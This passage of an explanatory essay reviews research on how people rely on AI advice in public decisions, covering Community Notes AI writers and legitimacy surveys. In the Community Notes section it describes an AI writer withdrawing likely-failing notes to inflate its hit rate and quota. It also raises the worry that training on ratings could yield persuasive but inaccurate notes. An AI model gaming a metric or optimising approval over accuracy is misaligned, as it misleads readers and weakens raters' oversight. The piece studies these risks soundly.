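With the accurate AI, a plain recommendation worked best. It led people to accept more of the right answers, and wrong answers were so rare that the other roles' protection against them could not make up for the drop in right answers accepted. With the weaker AI, the analyser did well, since people followed fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct predictions. The devil's advocate raised under-reliance at both levels of accuracy. It criticised correct answers as readily as wrong ones, so people could not tell which objections to take seriously.

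Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate consistently reduces over-reliance. Their evidence is weaker for the accurate AI, where they report a significant difference from the analyser but not from the recommender. That AI was wrong on only two of the 20 news items, so each person's over-reliance score depended on those two. With about 23 people in a group, there were fewer than 50 such judgements per role. The measure is also imprecise, because people who worked with the analyser or the devil's advocate never saw a verdict from the AI. They were counted as over-relying when they got an item wrong that the AI would also have got wrong.

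People were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate at either level of AI accuracy. When the AI was accurate, they also found the devil's advocate more demanding than the analyser. This matters for tools that people use by choice. For example, the ballot chatbot CivicChats has a mode that argues against the user's position, but that mode can only help voters who switch it on.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a system could change its role from case to case, recommending when it is confident and analysing when it is not. This would partly suit a street consultation, where the system could state how many comments mention parking, a count it is unlikely to get far wrong, and set out arguments for and against the cycle lane. But the approach depends on the system detecting when it might be wrong, and if it has overlooked nine comments about a kerb, it will not report any uncertainty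 about them.

Later work has not produced a remedy that works everywhere. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which the researchers' intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm, and six in which it had no clear effect. The fourth premise is therefore true in some settings and false in others, depending partly on how accurate the AI is.

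### Second opinions

A council can also weaken the AI's authority by adding another opinion, such as a resident's reading of the comments printed beside the AI summary. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They saw an AI model's answer for each of the 20 reviews, and 15 of those answers were correct.

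In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw the judgement of another crowd worker. Over-reliance on the AI fell and under-reliance rose, while accuracy did not change significantly. When the judgement came from the workers who agreed most often with the AI, over-reliance fell by 0.26 standard deviations and under-reliance rose by 0.14. The fall was larger than the rise, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. People who saw another worker's judgement also took longer to decide and felt more confident when they were right.

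Over-reliance fell most (by 0.44 standard deviations) with the workers who agreed with the AI least, on only 30% of the reviews. These workers were right on at most 55% of the reviews, little better than chance, even assuming they were right every time they agreed with the AI and on all five reviews that the AI got wrong. Yet they reduced over-reliance more than well-informed critics did. Disagreement seems to have made people doubt the AI whether or not the person who disagreed knew better.

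In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of their 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI model and others that it came from a person. The content of the opinion mattered, but the results were similar whichever source participants were told. This is further evidence against relying on wording alone.

The third experiment, with 336 participants, let people request a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice than comparable people who had no such option, and they did not reject more of the right advice. This suggests that people have some sense of when the AI needs checking. But the result appeared only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often, and it applies only to people who chose to ask. Across all participants, including those who never asked, less reliance on wrong advice again came with more rejection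 of right advice.

### Several AI advisers at once

Residents can now put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied what happens when such advisers agree. In their first experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AI models. Depending on their group, they predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Every model was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation written by a language model.

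Three advisers were somewhat better than one. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes and from 64% to 68% on dating, but did not change significantly on reoffending. Five advisers were no better than three, and when they split three to two, their advice did not improve people's answers.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table covers cases from the three-adviser groups where a person's first answer differed from most of the advisers' answers.

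| Task | Person wrong, advisers right: switched when all three agreed / when one dissented | Person right, advisers wrong: kept her answer when all three agreed / when one dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

On the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only about one time in five when all three advisers were wrong. A single dissenting adviser raised this to three in five. Some participants described social pressure, and one wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." Others reasoned that the majority was more likely to be correct. But dissent also made people less willing to accept a majority that was right, as it usually does. Participants who initially disagreed with the majority ended up with the correct answer about half the time, with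 or without a dissenter.

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that all are wrong is 0.3³ = 0.027. When they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are therefore right 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 93% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, the same as a single adviser. A resident who consults three chatbots usually cannot tell how much they have in common. If all three work from the council's summary, which leaves out the kerb, none of them will mention it, and the resident may take their agreement as confirmation that the summary is complete.

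In these experiments, each person considered the advice alone, but residents at a street meeting also hear from their neighbours. If ten residents have each asked the same chatbot about the plan and repeat its answer, the others hear one source's view from ten people. The pressure to agree may then be greater than a panel of machines can produce. Tsuchiya and Baba cite Solomon Asch's experiment, in which participants went along with a unanimous and plainly wrong group of people on 37% of the trials, and note that people generally feel less need to be accepted by a machine than by a human group. A council could ask residents to write down their own priorities before it circulates the draft, which would at least show how far the draft had moved them. This would probably not protect them fully, since participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment also gave their own answer first and often abandoned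 it when the advisers agreed with each other.

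## Community Notes, where AI systems write and people decide

The experiments on AI roles were short and used tasks set by researchers. Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, has used AI contributors in public since September 2025. AI contributors and human volunteers both write short notes on misleading posts, and the volunteers' ratings decide which notes the public sees.

X launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. To join, a person needs six months on X and a verified phone number, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). New volunteers can only rate notes. They can write notes once enough of their ratings have matched the final verdicts. Only other volunteers see a note until it is approved.

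Renault and colleagues, whose work Mohammadi and colleagues review, found that the average Community Note took 15 hours to appear, by which time the post had reached about 80% of its audience. In July 2025, X announced that AI systems could write notes too, under the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). Li, De and colleagues, a team of X staff and academics, gave the reasoning behind this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). They argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, so it should not matter who drafts them.

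### From a reader's doubt to an AI draft

An AI writer chooses posts from feeds that X compiles based on its users' behaviour. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes four feeds. A post can enter the largest after a single sign of doubt, such as a reply asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. It moves into smaller feeds as more people formally request a note. In June 2026, the largest feed received about 24,000 posts a day and the smallest about 430. New AI writers can use only the smallest feed, where posts have typically been online for ten hours. Human volunteers can write notes on any post at any time.

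Before its notes go to raters, an AI writer has to pass three checks on 50 test notes:

- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- A model that predicts how raters will react must score at least 30% of the notes above the weakest fifth of notes that raters found helpful. No more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

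Software runs all three checks, so an AI writer can be admitted before any person has rated one of its notes. But the third check indirectly reflects human judgement, because it uses a model that X trained on past ratings. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

After admission, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all counted notes

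Suppose raters have found 14 of a writer's 100 counted notes helpful and 4 not helpful, with 82 undecided. The writer's hit rate is (14 − 4) / 100 = 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. A rate of 15% allows 200 notes and 20% allows the maximum of 500, but a writer can never submit more than five times its recent daily average. If raters find eight of its last ten decided notes not helpful, the limit drops to two a day.

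This standard is demanding. Among human notes that had at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% were rated not helpful. The hit rate is the difference between the two, 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could usually write only five notes a day.

Operators of AI writers can submit more notes by withdrawing weak ones early or by using several accounts. The largest AI writer, which X's own team runs under the name Community Writer, withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A withdrawn note still counts in the total but can no longer receive a "not helpful" verdict. If the writer in the example had withdrawn its four unhelpful notes in time, its hit rate would have been 14% and its limit 170 notes a day instead of 50. X's team also uses several accounts. By the team's figures, its writer submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day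 in June, nearly three times the maximum for one account. The quota therefore seems to apply to each account separately, even when one team runs several.

### How raters who usually disagree approve a note

Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "note not needed". X shows a note publicly if enough people "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. To apply this rule, X uses what it calls a bridging algorithm, which tries to explain every rating with a simple formula:

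rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the raters' general tendency to approve notes, *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the slant of the note. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, captures approval that neither the raters' generosity nor their viewpoints explain. The note appears in public if this score is high enough.

X's algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, based on which people tend to agree with each other. In practice, these viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and right.

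Suppose that a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, that all raters are equally generous, and that *μ* is 0.5. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right +1. Two notes receive 100 ratings each:

- **Note A** gets 90 ratings from the left, all helpful, and 10 from the right, all unhelpful. A slant of −0.5 explains every rating (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the right), so its helpfulness score is 0.
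- **Note B** gets 50 ratings from each side, and 80% of each group find it helpful. Slant explains none of this approval, so its helpfulness score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Note B scores higher, even though Note A has more support. The real algorithm estimates all the terms at once from millions of ratings, and it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

Raters can turn down an AI note more easily than residents can turn down the street plan. If they reject or ignore a note, the post stays as it was. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, so it can't appear just because nobody objects. Anyone who has earned the right to write notes can also submit a rival note, which is scored the same way.

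But a note can be accurate without winning agreement across political camps. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. They also cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which a small share of biased raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. The rule protects readers from one-sided notes but leaves many false posts uncorrected.

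### How much AI systems write

In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown publicly, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes used only 22% of the ratings. The writer saves raters' time by skipping posts unlikely to get a successful note, discarding weak drafts and withdrawing notes that start badly. Miller and colleagues also report that the daily number of public notes, from people and AI systems together, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

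Earlier counts vary widely:

- Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight AI accounts that wrote between 5% and 10% of public notes each day.
- R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. They made up 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of public ones.
- Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of public notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

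Most of the difference comes from timing. AI accounts wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, so a seven-month average doesn't show how quickly the number grew. The counts also cover different writers, since R Street included every active AI account, while Miller and colleagues' 52% refers only to X's own.

It is harder to say whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared in public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the reverse when they ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.07% appeared in public, compared with 18.02% of the human notes.

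Li and Bakker attribute the lower rate to the AI's late start. Their AI system could write a note only after enough readers had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings (a median of 22 for the AI notes and 51 for the human ones), and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer covered, human notes succeeded 18.02% of the time, about twice the rate that R Street found for human notes in general. AI writers work from lists of posts that readers already doubt, whereas people also write about obscure posts that few raters see, so R Street's comparison partly measures which posts the writers chose.

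Li and Bakker also looked at individual ratings, which depend less on timing. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note scored higher 15.8% of the time, and it scored lower 13.2% of the time. Raters seem to find AI notes at least as good as human ones, but the margin is small when the same people judge both.

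Raters called AI notes unnecessary more often than human notes. In Li and Bakker's study, raters said that the post did not need a note in 36.6% of negative or lukewarm ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer often mistook jokes and personal opinions for factual claims, and R Street found the same weakness across all AI writers. But raters were less likely to call the AI notes biased and more likely to praise their sources.

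Most of these researchers have an interest in the result. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which develops the writer they evaluate. Li and Bakker built the writer they tested, and both had earlier argued for AI notes together with X staff. R Street, a think tank, uses its results to argue against European-style rules for online platforms and for keeping the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Indicator, a news site that sells subscriptions, is openly critical of the AI writers. X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can at least check many of the counts.

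### Whether the AI is still a contributor

Only people have the power to decide whether a note appears, which is one of the three powers that separate an authority from a contributor. R Street proposes adding AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than human ones. AI systems would then share this power, and even a small weight could matter for the many notes waiting for a tenth rating.

AI systems now have considerable control over which notes people can choose from. Among posts with a public note in June 2026, 42% had notes only from AI writers, so raters of these posts could choose only between an AI system's wording and no note. Miller and colleagues take the figure to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of many posts, but volunteers may never have seen some of the others, or may have decided that a second note was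 not worth the effort. The figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

Speed adds to this control. When X's writer and someone else both covered a post, X's writer had the first surviving note 60% of the time. A volunteer who arrives later has less reason to spend half an hour on research. So far there is little evidence that AI writers have driven people away. R Street found that people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports an 8.4% fall in monthly note writers, but it describes a community that was already shrinking in 2025, when AI notes were still a small share. Neither count covers the period when AI systems came to write half of public notes.

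Readers still influence what the AI writes about, because their requests fill the feeds. The residents had less influence with the street plan, where the council decided what the system should work on. But a post needs only one sign of doubt to enter the largest feed, so the AI writer has thousands of posts a day to choose from.

X's team trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful, and another to predict whether a note will succeed. Training on the ratings gives raters influence over future notes as well as the ones they rate. But it also makes their approval a weaker test, because the AI writer has learned what they tend to approve. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI systems might learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate.

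A made-up example shows how that could happen unnoticed. Suppose a writer drafts 100 notes, 90 accurate and 10 wrong. Raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 5% of the wrong ones, so on average 18.5 notes appear and 2.7% of them are wrong. Training then makes all the notes more persuasive, and raters approve 40% of the accurate notes and 20% of the wrong ones. Now 38 notes appear on average and 5.3% of them are wrong. The writer's success rate and the share of published notes that are wrong have both roughly doubled.

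To find out whether this is happening, experts would need to check a sample of AI notes without seeing the ratings. Miller and colleagues, R Street, and Li and Bakker all judge success mainly by ratings. Li and Bakker also compared sources and found that AI notes cited somewhat more credible outlets, but a note can misdescribe a credible source. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before X admitted AI writers.

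Raters catch some errors. Columbia Journalism Review found two AI notes with mistakes about Donald Trump that raters did not approve. One, on a post about an event in September 2025, stated that his presidency had ended in January 2021, and the other called him a "private citizen". These mistakes were easy to spot, however, and the low approval rate for notes in general does not show that people check them carefully. More than half of undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings, so most of these had failed for lack of attention, not because raters had found a fault.

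Each AI note is still a contribution, since people can freely reject it. Together, the AI writers have more influence than that suggests, because they largely determine which false posts get a correction and how it reads. Much of this influence belongs to X, which owns the platform, sets the scoring rules and runs the largest writer. Miller and colleagues point out that their writer uses the same public interface and must meet the same standards as everyone else's, and they have published its code. This reduces the risk of hidden favouritism, but X can still change the rules for every writer, including its own.

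### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X began testing a feature in which Grok drafts a note when one of the more successful volunteer writers requests it, and other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X as saying that the system then "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement". The volunteers cannot edit the text themselves. Similarly, participants in the Habermas Machine criticise a statement and leave the rewriting to the AI.

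De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts up to early May 2026. They used one AI model to sort the suggestions and another to judge whether the next version incorporated them.

| What the suggestion did | Share of all suggestions | Share taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the sources | 7.3% | 37.7% |
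| Proposed edits to the wording | 4.1% | 31.3% |
| Objected to the use of AI | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Expressed a moral or personal judgement | 6.7% | 1.2% |

A fact-checking system can reasonably prefer a better source to a personal opinion. But another 21.4% of suggestions were about Community Notes policy, mostly whether the post needed a note, and rewriting the note does little to address that objection. A "not helpful" verdict is usually final for a note in the ordinary system, but in Collaborative Notes it can prompt the AI to write another version, which people have to reject again. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

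Repeated drafting has not yet worn the raters down. De and colleagues found that 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Part of the reason is that few people rated them. A collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, half of what a note effectively needs to appear. The comparison is also unfair to collaborative notes because 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other note.

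Suggestions seem to improve the notes. On average, a note's last version scored higher than its first, and notes with seven or more versions improved most. De and colleagues also report that the best version beat the first, but this is weak evidence, since the best of several versions cannot score lower than the first. The suggestions also may not have caused the improvement, since the AI may have found better sources as more information became available.

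People still decide whether a collaborative note appears, and they can write a separate note if they dislike it. But they have less control over the wording than when they wrote notes themselves, because the AI decides which of their suggestions to use.

### The "No Kings" draft

In October 2025, an AI writer's unapproved note misled people outside Community Notes. After the "No Kings" protests in the United States, the broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of a large crowd in Boston. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, confirmed that the video showed the October protest.

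Raters never approved the note, so X never displayed it under the post. But volunteers could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on the draft and later deleted the tweet, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake.

Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reports that the account had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. Despite its good record with raters, the account made a serious error, and the approval rule worked as X intended but did not contain the damage.

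The rule controls what X displays, but it cannot stop people from copying a draft. R Street found 1.4 million participants in X's enrolment records, so many people could do this. A human volunteer could have made the same mistake, and a screenshot of it could have caused X the same problem. AI writers increase the risk mainly by producing more drafts. X could reduce the risk by printing "unapproved draft" across the text of every proposed note, which would make a screenshot harder to mistake for an approved note. Similarly, if a council circulates an AI draft before a meeting, a resident who sees only a photo of one page may think the council has already decided.

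### Who sees the AI label

X marks AI notes with purple text on the rating form and on each note's detail page, according to Miller and colleagues, so raters can see that an AI system wrote the note they are judging. Most other people see notes in the timeline, in a box under the post, and Miller and colleagues mention no AI label there. These readers apparently learn that an AI system wrote a note only if they open its detail page.

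X's own AI writer accounted for 55% of all views of public notes in June 2026. If the box in the timeline carries no label, more than half of those views were of AI text that readers were not told was AI-written. X could reply that readers rely on the raters' approval, which works the same way for every note. That is a fair defence as long as raters check the notes properly, but readers still cannot take the author into account for themselves.

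Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of the label. Li and Bakker's results do not isolate its effect, because all of their AI notes carried the label and none of the human notes did. The higher ratings for AI notes therefore reflect both the text and the label, which may have raised the ratings, lowered them or made no difference. R Street also could not tell whether raters treat a note differently when they recognise it as AI-written. Some volunteers objected on principle to AI in Collaborative Notes, but their objections do not show how this dislike affects their ratings. X could measure the label's effect by hiding it from a random half of raters for a few weeks and comparing how the two groups rate the same notes, including notes that experts have found to be wrong.

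## How much influence people accept from AI in public decisions

A council with a good street plan still needs residents to accept it, including those who voted against it. Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy and distinguish three kinds. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in the decision. Process legitimacy, often called throughput legitimacy, comes from a procedure people consider fair and open. Output legitimacy comes from results people think solve the problem. Researchers usually measure all three by asking people, so they learn what people accept, not necessarily what works best.

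### Preferred weights

In *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (2021), Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues asked 1,025 managers across five studies to divide decisions between humans and machines. Acceptance rose with the human share up to about 70% human and 30% machine, then levelled off. The managers were therefore willing to give machines some share of a decision, though they found shares smaller than 30% about as acceptable. Their answers do not show which split produces the best decisions, and residents may want something different from managers.

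UK participants in the three studies of *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also gave AI a modest role. They wanted it to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide alone. They thought that AI, like experts, contributed more to output legitimacy than to the other two kinds of legitimacy, and they found it more suitable for decisions that involve little ideology. By that standard, an AI system could estimate the traffic on the street but should have less influence on whether cyclists or drivers get the space.

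People may want AI to have only a small share in decisions without distrusting it, because they also divide power among humans. *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) reported two studies in which people wanted all three groups to have a say, with a different weight for each.

### What a weight of 30% could mean

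Suppose the council promises that the AI system will have 30% of the say over the street and the residents 70%. It could keep this promise in at least three ways:

- It could average scores. Residents give plan A 60 points and plan B 50, while the AI gives them 40 and 80. Plan A gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 points and plan B gets 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59, so B wins although residents preferred A. The AI prevails whenever the gap between its two scores is more than 2.3 times the residents' gap in the other direction.
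- It could count votes. If 70 residents have one vote each and the AI has 30, the AI needs only 21 residents on its side to win by 51 to 49. Together with 30% of the residents, it can outvote the other 70%. But if the residents first settle the matter among themselves and then cast all 70 votes as a block, the AI never affects the result.
- It could divide the questions. The AI settles 30 questions out of 100 and the residents settle the rest. The AI's influence then depends on whether its 30 questions concern the colour of the bollards or the number of parking spaces.

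The same percentage can give the AI no influence or enough to defeat a large majority. The percentage also doesn't measure agenda control, which made the drafter in the parking model powerful without a vote.

The weight of advice has an exact meaning, but a council cannot set it in advance because it depends on how people respond. The AI's share of the wording is a different quantity. When a manager or a resident accepts "30% machine weight", nobody knows which of these arrangements they have in mind. Experiments that describe a procedure are easier to interpret.

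### Human, hybrid and AI-only decisions

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an April 2019 experiment with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. Each participant saw the same pie chart of spending and read one of three short texts about how the European Union might divide its annual budget. In the first, politicians decide, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decides alone, and in the third, an AI system suggests the decision and politicians pass it. Participants then rated the arrangement they had read about on five-point scales. The table compares the two AI arrangements with politicians deciding alone.

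| | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens have a say | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Process: fair and appropriate | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Output: reaches the budget's goals | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Output: acceptance of the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

People were less willing to accept the same budget when they believed an AI system had set it alone. Approval by politicians removed most of this disadvantage, except on input legitimacy, where even the existing process scored only 1.9 out of 5.

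In the hybrid arrangement, as in the street plan, the AI system writes the proposal and people approve it. Participants rated this about as fair as a decision by politicians alone, even though the AI had chosen what the politicians would consider. However, the panel was better educated than the general population, and its members answered before most people had used a language model. The lack of a clear difference also does not prove that the two arrangements are equally acceptable.

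A later experiment with a more concrete decision had similar results. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 people in Germany about choosing sites for wind turbines. Half read that an AI system proposes sites using technical data and information about local acceptance, and half read that a citizens' council makes the first selection. In both versions, a regional authority gives final approval. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, with no detectable difference on process or output.

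Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a sense of emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and showed half of the participants a quotation from Germany's economics minister that described energy as a weapon. The quotation made no detectable difference. But participants who had not seen it also considered national security fairly relevant to the decision, so the two groups may have differed too little for a fair test.

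The experiment does not isolate the effect of AI, because the human version included a citizens' council, which German planning does not routinely use. The AI version might have done better against an ordinary planning procedure. Participants also gave the two versions similar ratings on whether people could have a say, about 3.0 out of 5 for the citizens' council and about 2.8 for the AI system, even though the AI system only worked from data about residents. Perhaps participants assumed that they would never sit on the citizens' council themselves. A local council that relied on such ratings could conclude that collecting data about residents is almost as good as asking them.

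### The AI penalty in deliberation

A public consultation also depends on people deciding to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied this in February 2025 with 1,850 people in Germany, selected to match the population by age, gender, region and education. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, a human performed the task, and in the other three an AI system did. After each description, participants rated how interested they would be in joining such a discussion and what quality they expected.

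Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI system performed the task (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is clear in their data but small compared with how much answers varied from person to person, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality.

The penalty was larger for people who worried about AI. Interest fell by an estimated 0.30 points among people with average concern about AI's risks, by about 0.47 points among those whose concern was one standard deviation higher, and by about 0.13 points among those whose concern was one standard deviation lower. The penalty was also smaller for people who saw more benefits in AI, or who thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference.

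Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI instead of education or income. This could also make over-trust worse, because if residents who distrust AI stay away, the meeting may lose some of the people most likely to ask what the summary left out.

In an exploratory comparison of tasks, people were especially reluctant to accept AI systems that summarise comments, organise arguments or combine opinions, which are the jobs councils most want to use them for. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones. This difference may be reasonable, because a resident can look up a disputed fact more easily than she can find out which comments a summary omits.

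These answers seem to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements. In the journal version of their study, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that much of this research pays or requires people to take part, whereas real deliberation is voluntary. Both findings could hold if people like the AI's work once they have seen it, but the prospect of AI involvement discourages them from taking part. Their own study has a similar gap, since people can express interest in a survey without committing to anything, and their answers may not predict who comes to a meeting.

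### A survey in which half chose AI help

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public participation in AI governance, reported more enthusiasm in 2026. It surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and asked how they would most like their community to handle decisions. Almost half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, while 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them and 8.4% wanted a human to do so. When CIP asked about particular areas, more people chose AI assistance than human assistance, for example 47.8% compared with 28.0% for spending local taxes.

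The wording of the questions may explain much of the contrast with the German study. CIP's most popular option describes a personal helper that leaves the decision to the respondent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described an AI system that runs part of the discussion for everyone, so it could affect whether other people hear what a participant says. A resident may want a chatbot to explain the street plan to her and still want a person to summarise the 400 comments.

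The question format also differed, with CIP's respondents picking the arrangement they liked most and the Germans rating one description at a time. Some of the 49.7% may have cared more about deciding for themselves than about involving AI, since few people wanted to hand over the decision even to a human.

In other answers to CIP's survey, support was lower when the AI would have more power. While 38.0% said people should use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would make that common ground the basis for new policies or rules. And 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% were comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place.

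Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and about AI or robots that make decisions instead of them. In both countries, support was higher for helping than for replacing. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap, and the role described in the question affects support.

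Differences in wording and sample may still explain part of the gap between CIP and the German study. CIP recruited its respondents online, 67% of them were under 35, and it warns that the survey is not a representative poll. To separate the effects of wording and sample, researchers could show the same group of people both a personal AI helper and an AI system that runs the discussion, each alongside a human who does the same job.

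### Accepting a decision one voted against

People on the losing side of a decision have the most reason to question it. Political scientists call their acceptance of it "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people accept a defeat more readily when they can hear the experiences behind other people's views.

The 181 participants, crowd workers in the United States, voted on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had earlier talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half of each group then explored a chart that placed every interviewee according to how strongly a language model predicted that person would support the proposal. They opened the profiles of three people with different views, read extracts from the interviews and could listen to the recordings.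 Finally, all participants learned that the decision had gone against them.

People who had explored the chart trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and reported a better understanding of how the decision was made (0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it (0.34, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64), but their support for the proposals did not measurably change.

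The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly increase their trust. Among interviewees, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and took the defeat harder. If so, the residents who contribute most may be the hardest for a council to satisfy.

People who saw no chart only voted and then read the outcome, so they had little reason to trust the result. One of them called the experience "so impersonal". The experiment therefore does not show that the chart works better than an ordinary meeting where residents hear each other speak. The recorded voices may also have mattered more than anything the AI did.

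The results that participants saw were simulated. The researchers chose which profiles to display so that everyone was on the losing side. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly favoured it. This is a sensible way to study losers' consent, but it means the chart raised trust in outcomes that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

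In later interviews, some participants said they had wondered whether the percentages were real. One was reassured by hearing their own recording on the chart. The recordings were genuine, but they could not show whether the people on the chart were a fair sample. Similarly, if the street council printed five moving, authentic comments beside its summary, residents might trust the summary more, but the comments would not help them find the missing request for a dropped kerb.

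### Acceptance without checking

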